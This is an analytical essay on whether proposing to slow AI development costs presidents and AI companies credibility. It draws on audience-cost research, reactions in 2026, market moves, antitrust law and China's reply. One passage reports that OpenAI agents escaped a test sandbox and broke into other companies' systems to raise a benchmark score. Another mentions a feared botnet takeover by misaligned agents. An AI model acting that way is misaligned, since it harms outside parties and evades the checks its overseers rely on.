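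The figures from Levy and colleagues show no average loss of approval for belligerence, since the president who threatened and fought had 53% approval and the one who stayed out had 51%. But an average can conceal opposite reactions. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), Brutger and Kertzer used survey experiments and automated text analysis to study what people think damages a country's reputation. They found that hawks worried about inconsistency, while doves worried just as much about belligerence and intervention.

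The same offer could therefore do serious political damage to one leader and almost none to another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dropping a vow to win the AI race lowers a president's approval by 20 points among hawks and raises it by 10 among doves. If hawks make up 70% of the president's own party and doves the rest, approval within the party falls by 11 points (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10). If hawks make up 40% of the whole electorate, national approval falls by only two points. A president who fears a primary challenge, or who depends on the party's votes in Congress, might plausibly stay silent even though national approval would barely change.

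Researchers also disagree about what people are punishing. In the study by Levy and colleagues, worry about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained much of the penalty, while judgements of the president's competence had weaker and less consistent effects. Work with Nicholas Sambanis, described in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), found instead that people care more about whether a leader seems competent than how he or she manages the nation's reputation, and that earlier research had overestimated audience costs. If that is right, being accused of naivety should hurt a leader more at home than being accused of lacking resolve, because trusting a rival who cheats is a failure of judgement.

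The closest research on new offers is Ryan Brutger's *The Power of Compromise* (2020), which challenges the conventional view that leaders who compromise lose their constituents' respect. Brutger argues that leaders can reduce or even eliminate this domestic penalty by proposing the compromise themselves. This conflicts with the assumption that proposing a compromise harms a leader's image more than accepting one. Perhaps both are true for different audiences, with a rival asking why the leader needs a deal while voters see someone taking charge. If so, a leader who waits for the other side to propose may avoid suspicion abroad but look passive at home.

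### What the historical record shows

Snyder and Borghard doubted that survey answers are a good guide to real politics. A respondent who has just read two short paragraphs about a threat and a retreat will almost certainly notice the contradiction, whereas news coverage of a real crisis may barely mention it. They reviewed international crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states and found hardly any leaders who suffered because they had failed to carry out a threat.

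They give three reasons. Leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit themselves, preferring to warn of unspecified "grave consequences" and keep their options open. The public cares more about whether a policy works than whether it matches an earlier speech. Authoritarian governments that receive such threats do not seem to reason about the other side's voters as the theory requires.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest example of an ultimatum, and in their account the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish it. They count the Iran hostage crisis as a case where the public did punish the leader. Even there, they argue, a historian would have to show that people objected to the bluff itself, since a public that wanted force from the start would have been angry anyway. They found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

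They make a similar point about the standoff between Britain and France at Fashoda on the Nile in 1898. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, published his hard-line diplomatic correspondence, and some observers thought this had locked Britain into its position. But Salisbury had been inclined to be more flexible until he faced a public already furious at the French and cabinet members pressing him to stand firm. That pressure explains why he committed himself, so the commitment adds little to an explanation of Britain's firmness.

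In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs, according to *Audience cost*. Defenders of the theory can reply that careful leaders avoid situations in which they would face such costs. Snyder and Borghard think this reply goes too far, because leaders do sometimes back down after a threat, and historians can study what happened to them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* treats both the existence of audience costs and how to measure them as still disputed.

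Snyder and Borghard did find audience costs as a secondary influence in a few crises, but only where the public was already hawkish before the leader made any threat. They also found plenty of evidence that people care about national honour, whether or not the leader has threatened anyone. For a leader considering restraint on AI, having once promised to win the race may therefore matter less than the experiments suggest. But a leader who made no such promise is not safe either, because a public that sees AI as a contest for national honour can object to the offer itself. Much then depends on how hawkish the public is about AI and whether people expect the policy to succeed.

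### Washington's answer in September 2026

The reaction to Amodei's call suggests how critics might respond to a president who proposed the same thing. Their accusations imply different things about the person making the proposal.

Naivety was the most common charge, though critics seldom used the word. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) quotes the House Speaker telling CNN on 13 September that Congress had to resist an emergency moratorium "because China will overlap us". He had been asked about regulation, and *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he gave the same warning about government rules in general. The argument works only if China carries on while the United States stops. Trump made a similar assumption the next day, writing in the post quoted by Chitwood that only China was happy about the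 "conspiracy" against AI.

Leavy (2026) also made the charge in the press, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy described two ways to win the AI race, reaching superintelligence first or making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and argued that Amodei's plan threatens both. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Amodei wants inspectors, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so Leavy concludes that the plan would hold back American open models while Chinese ones spread through the developing world.

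Leavy's argument is stronger than Johnson's because it does not depend entirely on a one-sided pause. Even if both countries slowed development of their most advanced models, the United States could lose users abroad if its rules discouraged open release and China did not accept the same rules. Johnson argued against a halt by the United States alone, which Amodei had not proposed.

Johnson treated mutual commitments differently from a moratorium. Two days after the CNN interview he repeated that a moratorium would lose the American edge, but Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another". He rejected an international agency to regulate AI, and said companies that wanted to slow down should do so. He objected to a legal halt that bound only Americans,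 so a president who offered Beijing a reciprocal limit would not necessarily have lost his support.

Trump's other remarks come closer to a charge of weak resolve. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". In a phone call broadcast at a conference the next day, he called the danger a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. Anyone who accepts this will think that a person who wants to slow down is afraid of a danger that doesn't exist. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China won has a related effect, because it implies that no accident or disruption would be serious enough to justify giving up ground. However, he said this before the call for a slowdown, so it was not a reply.

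None of these critics suggested that Amodei wanted a slowdown because America was losing. Trump insisted that America was winning, and even Leavy, who thinks the country is behind in open models, took this as a reason to speed up. The fear of appearing to be behind therefore seems to matter least for an American leader.

Trump's former adviser David Sacks attacked the companies' motives. In posts quoted by Garekar, he accused Amodei of regulatory capture and said that AI companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If the models were frightening enough, he wrote, the companies should slow down and stop pretending that they needed permission. A president with no shares in an AI company would be less open to this distrust of a business rival's intentions, but more open to the charge of naivety, because governments, rather than companies,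 would have to rely on China keeping its word.

All of these replies were aimed at company executives, and no senior official had made the offer. They show which arguments a president's opponents could use, but not how many voters those arguments would persuade. There are signs that the public is less hawkish. With the midterm elections less than seven weeks away, Garekar reported growing pressure on lawmakers to act as opinion on AI and data centres soured. State legislators were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*. But their constituents complained mainly about electricity, water and noise, and a voter who opposes a nearby data centre may still want the United States to beat China.

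Some politicians who favour limits seem to have this voter in mind. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who chairs a group called Humans First, has criticized the rapid spread of data centres. When Fox News asked her about the moratorium, she pre-empted the charge of weakness by calling for guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

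The administration also offered Beijing forms of cooperation that did not involve slowing down. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 16 September that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Four days later he said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. By November, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the two governments had a dialogue that included exchanges on how to test advanced models before release but no commitment to slow development. So Bessent could commit publicly to winning and still cooperate with China, as long as the cooperation did not slow development.

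### What a poll would have to ask

To learn how much public support for slowing AI depends on China, a pollster would have to ask some people about a pause that binds only American companies and others about one that binds both countries. If support were much lower for the American-only pause, that would suggest that voters share Johnson's worry and that a leader can answer it by proposing the mutual version.

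Even this comparison would not measure how much proposing the pause hurts a leader's image. A voter could support a mutual pause and still think less of the president who asked for it first, or oppose the pause and admire the president's courage. The experiments by Tomz, by Levy and colleagues, and by Kertzer and Brutger do not settle the question, because they test threats and promises about military force rather than proposals to limit AI.

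A direct test would keep the agreement the same and vary who proposed it. Some respondents would read that the American president proposed a verified mutual pause and China accepted, and the rest would read that China proposed it and the president accepted. Both groups would then rate the president's strength and judgement. Because the policy and its outcome are the same, any difference in ratings would be the effect of who proposed it. Telling half of each group that the president had earlier vowed to win the AI race would show how much of any drop in ratings comes from breaking that promise. Another version, in which China refuses the president's offer, would test the outcome that proposers presumably fear most.

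Such an experiment would need a large sample. With 370 people in each group, as in the study by Levy and colleagues, the margin of error on a difference in approval is about seven points. A study of that size could detect a penalty of 22 points but could easily miss one of three. Measuring a difference to within three points would require roughly 2,100 people in each group. Even a three-point penalty could decide a close election, and a president's advisers would probably treat it as a reason to let the other side go first.

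## What an AI company risks by proposing to slow down

A company that proposes to slow AI development does not face voters, but its investors can sell their shares, its customers and engineers can move to a competitor, and officials can restrict its products. Between July and September 2026, the heads of the leading American laboratories publicly supported a slower pace. Their experience is direct evidence of how these groups respond, and no comparable evidence exists for presidents.

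### What each audience may conclude

Investors are likely to conclude that growth will fall. Before its share sale, Anthropic was advertising a total addressable market (the revenue available if every possible customer bought) of $30 trillion, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Slower development would delay some of that revenue. If pacing delayed all of a company's profits by one year, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the company would be worth about 9% less (1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91). A trillion-dollar company would lose about $90 billion, before counting any further loss from damage to its image.

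Amodei has tried to reassure this audience. On 15 September he said at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference, that people were getting only 5 to 10% of the value AI could provide, so sales could keep growing while development slowed (정, 2026, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). He has a financial interest in this estimate because he is about to sell shares. But if it is even roughly right, a company could slow its research for a year and lose much less than 9%.

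Competitors see a proposal to slow down as a chance to get ahead. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the passage and agrees that a lone pause would accomplish little.

Recruits and customers may think the company is behind its competitors, or expect it to fall behind. Some staff feel differently. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July employee statement, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. But people choosing between job offers may not think like people who already work at a laboratory. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, arguing that a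 joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleges collusion and does not mention weakness.

Regulators and the public tend to suspect self-interest when an AI company proposes slowing down, and officials may respond to the company's warning by restricting its own products. The investor Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June 2026 Amodei asked the government to block dangerous AI, and days later the government took Anthropic's two best models off the market for about three weeks. Parekh traces the decision to a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, so Amodei's request probably did not cause it. Still, other executives could see that asking for controls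 had not protected Anthropic from being restricted.

### Catching up or shutting the door

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Tens of thousands of people signed, and, as Felstead notes, no laboratory paused. Among the leaders of AI companies only Musk supported the letter, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

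Musk had incorporated his own AI company that same month. When the press found out in April, the obvious explanation for sceptics was that he had signed the letter because he was behind and wanted time to catch up. The letter's terms made this suspicion plausible, since a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI while allowing any company below that level to keep training until it got there.

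Two months after the letter, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, TIME reported, but it did not call for anyone to stop work. The three had not signed the letter, which called for a pause, yet they were willing to sign this much more frightening warning. Fear of looking weak could explain the difference, and so could commercial interest. Amodei gives a third reason in his September essay. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too limited to teach researchers much about controlling later ones.

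A limit can help the leader or the followers, depending on its form. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some test and a follower's scores 85, and both gain five points a month. The follower is three months behind. A six-month ceiling at 100 lets the follower catch up after three months. If both companies instead halve their speed, the follower stays 15 points behind, but its lag doubles to six months. A follower that proposes a ceiling therefore looks as if it wants to catch up, and a leader that proposes an equal slowdown looks as if it wants to stay ahead.

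Safety rules can also favour leaders by being expensive to follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics call this regulatory capture. That accusation assumes the company is strong, so only the suspicion of wanting to catch up makes a company look weak, and it falls mainly on followers.

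### From the July essays to the September call

The calls of 2026 began as proposals for testing. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Hassabis proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" on 14 July that would examine models before release. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become binding. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. Altman had his own plan for a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. On 27 July he published another essay calling for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation.

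During this exchange, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models working on their own over many steps) had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused its model training because of it.

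The employee statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week later, on 28 July. It described companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta as well as Amodei and several of his co-founders. OpenAI helped with the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison.

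The blogger thezvi reproduces a first-day count of signatories by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The percentages are approximate because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Almost no one from Musk's company signed. About 4% of staff at the other three companies did, including a much larger share of the best-known researchers. These shares are weak evidence of what everyone else thought, since many employees may not have seen the statement on its first day. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names. Some may just have wanted privacy, but the number suggests that signing even a request to prepare for a slowdown felt risky to some staff.

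In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, resigned, saying that the two companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Their posts caused an uproar and pushed industry leaders to respond, according to *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a CNBC report.

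Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. This made it a little easier for OpenAI to agree with him, since the accident was now slightly harder to treat as OpenAI's private failure.

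Anthropic could take only the first of Amodei's three steps, admitting outside evaluators, on its own. Parekh summarizes the other two. Regulation would cover every leading American laboratory, so that none lost business by slowing down. Amodei preferred "checkpoints" to limits on computing power because he thought companies could get around the limits more easily. For example, a model able to break out of common test environments would need certified alignment before release. Internationally, he considered a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement barely possible. He thought a full pause was unlikely any time soon.

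A checkpoint stops whichever company reaches it first, usually the leader. Anthropic would probably have been among the first to wait, which weakens the accusation that Amodei was shutting out competitors. The accusation still has some force, because a company that already has evaluators on site might also get its certificate sooner.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, and Nadella did so over the weekend. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. He also told Fortune, in an interview published that Saturday, that OpenAI would probably wait until the following year to go public. Anthropic kept to its plan for an autumn listing, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

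### Jensen Huang's dissent

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, took the other side. On 24 July he had got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to back a letter defending open-weight models. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). By mid-September he was less accommodating. Speaking after Amodei at Dreamforce, he said that safety was the top priority but also an engineering problem, and that nobody had to trade speed for it. He said a company that could not confirm that a product was safe could simply not release it, and he saw no need for new laws. A few days later he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero and that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI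 to be developed*). He also pressed Amodei about his warnings at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*).

Nvidia earns money from every large training run, so Huang had at least as strong an interest in the outcome as Amodei. Still, his August remark was the closest any of these executives came to calling a company weak for proposing to slow down. If only laboratories that feel out of control need to slow down, a laboratory that asks to slow down has admitted that it cannot control its models. This admission would hurt a company whose customers pay for reliability, and it would hurt OpenAI most, because the July break-in had already given people reason to believe it. The remark is a weaker objection to a joint slowdown, because a company can fully control its own models and still worry about its competitors' models.

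### What the share prices show

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the weekend's news, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed down 0.5%. Chip stocks fell much further. In South Korea SK Hynix lost over 6% and Samsung over 4%, and in early European trading ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, was down more than 4%. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, gives figures for several of the companies most closely involved, and Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports which large technology companies rose.

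| Company | Share price on 14 September | Connection with the call |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Down 10.7% | Large investor in OpenAI, which had just postponed its listing |
| Nvidia | Down 3.4% | Huang opposed a slowdown |
| SpaceX | Down 2% | Musk agreed with Amodei |
| Alphabet | Up | Parent of Google DeepMind, where Hassabis agreed |
| Microsoft | Up | Nadella agreed |
| Meta | Up | Chief scientist signed the July statement |

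Nvidia's shares fell, while those of Alphabet and Microsoft, whose leaders had endorsed a slowdown, rose. If investors had been punishing companies for looking weak, the reverse should have happened. Roytburg has a better explanation, that investors were separating companies that depend on continued AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. A slower race would let Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reduce the enormous sums they spend on chips and data centres, and their suppliers would lose orders.

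The two falls that might look like punishment are hard to interpret. SoftBank's shareholders learned the same weekend that they would wait longer for the cash from OpenAI's listing, which could by itself explain a large drop. AI is only part of SpaceX's business. To isolate the effect of Musk's statement, an analyst would first subtract the move expected from the market that day. If SpaceX shares usually move one and a half times as much as the index, a 0.5% fall in the index accounts for 0.75 percentage points of the 2% fall, leaving 1.25. Many technology shares move by more than that on days with no news about them.

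At the same time, oil had risen above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government debt had briefly touched 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88%. Investors had been worrying for some time that AI shares were too expensive. AI shares fell much further on 5 November, when Nvidia was down 8.3% and the chip company AMD 15.9% by late morning. AP's *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026) attributes that fall to high borrowing costs and election results that could slow the building of data centres. It is a useful comparison for any executive who remembers September as the time when talk of safety sank AI shares.

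Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September, so there are no share prices to show how investors viewed the two companies that had gone furthest. Investors may also have doubted that a slowdown would happen, in which case the day's small price movements would understate what a real one would cost. The evidence is enough to cast doubt on the idea that Alphabet's and Microsoft's images suffered much. It is very weak evidence about a company whose entire business is selling AI and that is about to offer shares to the public.

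### Why rivals agreed within a day

The agreement of 12 September was less sudden than it seemed. Altman had told reporters at the Capitol in late July that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials. Hassabis had published a plan for testing that could lead to binding rules. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, so he had less to retract than anyone. Each of them had already taken most of whatever risk came with being associated with the idea.

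The employee statement probably made it easier for executives at OpenAI and Google to ask for the means to slow down. Because their own senior researchers had already asked for this, an executive who agreed would hardly have looked weak to his staff, and one who refused might have had to explain himself to them. The statement explains less about Musk, since most of his employees had not signed it.

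Recent incidents gave everyone a reason to speak up other than being behind. Martin ranks the Hugging Face break-in first among the causes of the change in opinion, followed by evidence that people had tried to use Anthropic's models for research relevant to biological weapons. But the break-in became public more than seven weeks before the essay, so it can explain why the leaders were ready to agree but not why they did so on the same Saturday. The resignation and the posts that followed it fit that timing better.

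Anthropic's lead may have mattered most for the timing. Because it was ahead, it could make the first call without seeming to beg for time, and the others then only had to accept. OpenAI would have looked very different if it had made the first call on 22 July, the day after it disclosed the break-in. The nearest comparison is the 2023 letter, which Musk supported when he was behind in AI and which no other head of an AI company joined him in supporting. One failure and one success cannot prove that being ahead made the difference, because the models were also far less capable in 2023.

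Agreeing also committed nobody to much, since the replies reported that weekend endorsed the principle without giving a date or a rate of progress. A company can sincerely favour a joint slowdown and still intend to race until there is one, so the replies are weak evidence about what the companies would do. They are somewhat better evidence about the risk to image, because people who feared ridicule for talking about a slowdown would presumably have kept quiet.

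### The charge of warning and racing at once

Karpf, who often dissects the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but says that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." He agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers of AI worse, but he objects to letting the companies set the limits. He thinks that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise any of them when it becomes inconvenient. The company already does the testing that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf would rather have the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, hold the industry liable for harm.

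Going public on schedule does not prove that Amodei is only slightly worried, since Anthropic could argue that it needs money to stay near the frontier and influence what happens there. Karpf's case for outside enforcement is stronger because it does not depend on judging anyone's motives. If a company can withdraw a promise at will, even a sincere one protects the public only as long as the company wants to keep it.

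Karpf points out that Anthropic was also winning the race it wanted to slow, and had just posted two consecutive profitable quarters. He concludes that Amodei's concern, though genuine, comes second to his commercial ambitions. Martin puts more weight on the market, which gives even a sincere company a strong reason not to slow down.

In the September essay, Amodei had already made Anthropic's case for warning about AI while racing to build it. He argues that refusing to build the technology would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to compete on safety and get others to follow, and he acknowledges that this has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. OpenAI is less exposed to a charge of hypocrisy because it had promised less. When it endorsed the July statement,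 it said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Amodei's argument is coherent if a lone pause would only change who leads. It becomes weaker as Anthropic gets further ahead, since a company could give up some of its lead and still be first. Anyone who wants Anthropic to stop alone has to explain why the world would be safer if the others continued. Nothing in Karpf's criticism suggests that Anthropic is weak. A leading company that proposes restraint while it keeps releasing models loses credibility, and it loses more if its proposal was specific enough for people to check.

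### Why agreeing may be illegal

Competition law adds a risk that governments do not face when they negotiate with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead warns that a coordinated pause, in which competitors promise not to develop or release products, could look like an agreement to limit output.

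A good motive may not protect a company under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." An AI laboratory would have to persuade a court that AI is fundamentally different. Felstead thinks that argument may have some merit, but expects company lawyers to worry more about years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal promises.

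The more credible an agreement to pause is, the greater its legal risk, because the notification, inspection and penalties for cheating that make it credible also prove that an agreement exists. In a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers are told and stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract to stop, a court might automatically rule it illegal. Having each company sign separately with a shared auditor is easier to defend than a joint contract, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

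The lawsuit of 18 September shows how little may be needed to start a case. According to Huamani, the subscribers treat the public replies of 12 September as coordination and say it began with the July employee statement. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. It is doubtful that social media posts amount to an agreement, but the subscribers are using the posts that made Amodei look less isolated as evidence against everyone who wrote them.

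Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Opponents of monopoly also criticized the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

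Most competition lawyers seem to think that companies need no antitrust exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. That was the most common answer when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of experts about agreements to slow the release of AI. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one expert who recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though such a letter would not stop a private lawsuit. Felstead thinks that a statute requiring developers to stop at defined levels of capability would solve most of the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he sees no sign of such a statute coming soon.

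For now, the law discourages a nervous chief executive from privately asking rivals whether they would agree to slow down. It is legally safer to announce the company's own intentions publicly and see who follows, but this exposes the company to every audience's reaction before it knows whether rivals will agree. The law also makes silence harder to interpret, because a laboratory that says nothing about slowing down may be afraid of looking weak or may be following its lawyers' advice.

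## Obstacles that remain when nobody looks weak

Suppose everyone already knew how strong each government was and how much harm it was willing to endure. An offer to slow AI would not make the proposer look weak, because it would reveal nothing new about that government. Governments might still fail to agree because they distrusted the proposer, feared what inspectors would see, or expected to do better without a deal. If these obstacles would prevent most agreements anyway, removing the fear of looking weak would achieve little.

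### One plan under three names

In January 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. Its first stage would have halved strategic weapons over five to eight years, according to the National Security Archive. Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues described the plan to pedestrians in the United States and asked which country it favoured, varying only who they said had proposed it.

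| Author named | Share who thought the plan favoured the US or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) calls this tendency to rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it "reactive devaluation". The pedestrians were judging the plan's terms, so they could mark it down without thinking the Soviet Union weak. Attributing the plan to Gorbachev instead of the analysts lowered its rating by 36 points, while attributing it to Reagan raised it by only ten, though there was less room to rise from 80% than to fall.

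Some of this suspicion may have been reasonable. Few pedestrians could work out which country would lose more from a cut in missiles, but governments usually propose terms that suit them, so knowing who made the proposal was a useful clue to whom it favored. A proposal from a government that is winning may arouse even more suspicion than one from a weak government, since the winning side has no obvious reason to give anything up.

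The officials who negotiate treaties were more receptive than the pedestrians. Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* credits the plan with helping make possible the Reykjavik summit that October, which produced no agreement but gave new energy to the arms talks. Reactive devaluation makes it harder to win acceptance for an offer, but in this case it did not prevent negotiation.

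### How China read the slowdown call

China's official reply to Amodei's September call was brief. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticizing "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asking all parties to promote open and inclusive development. He did not call the Americans weak or say whether China would slow down. The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked him to elaborate and to assess the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. Guo began by saying that China had noted the remarks from people in the American industry, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026).

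*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that an editorial in the state-run Global Times had already dismissed Amodei's essay as a disguised attempt to hold China back. Three days later the newspaper interviewed Chinese experts. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wanted the others to stop while it kept running.

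Ma also said that the rapid improvement of Chinese models had made American companies nervous. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. So even a proposal from the side in the lead was taken partly as a sign of weakness, as well as a plot to stay ahead. A state newspaper chose the experts, however, so the interviews are better evidence of what Beijing was content for people to read than of what its officials believed.

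The essay itself also gave Chinese readers reasons for suspicion. Castillo and Chan point out that Amodei said global pacing would require cooperation with China, but also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could object to those terms no matter who wrote them. To measure how much of the hostility was reactive devaluation, a researcher would have to show Chinese respondents a slowdown plan without the chip controls and attribute it to American, Chinese and neutral authors.

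The chip dispute had already come up in private talks between the United States and China. In 2024 the two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI risk, in Geneva. Washington sent senior security officials and technical experts. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Beijing sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips.

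Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, remembers the talks more favourably. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that they produced no significant results, but that both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. If the harsher account is right, the Chinese officials were saying what they wanted in return for cooperating. A delegation mainly concerned with not looking weak would hardly have begun by drawing attention to how much the chip controls hurt.

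In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even this simple agreement took over a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan, partly because the Chinese are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. China's relationship with its ally Russia was another obstacle unrelated to looking weak, because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and the agreement exposed that difference.

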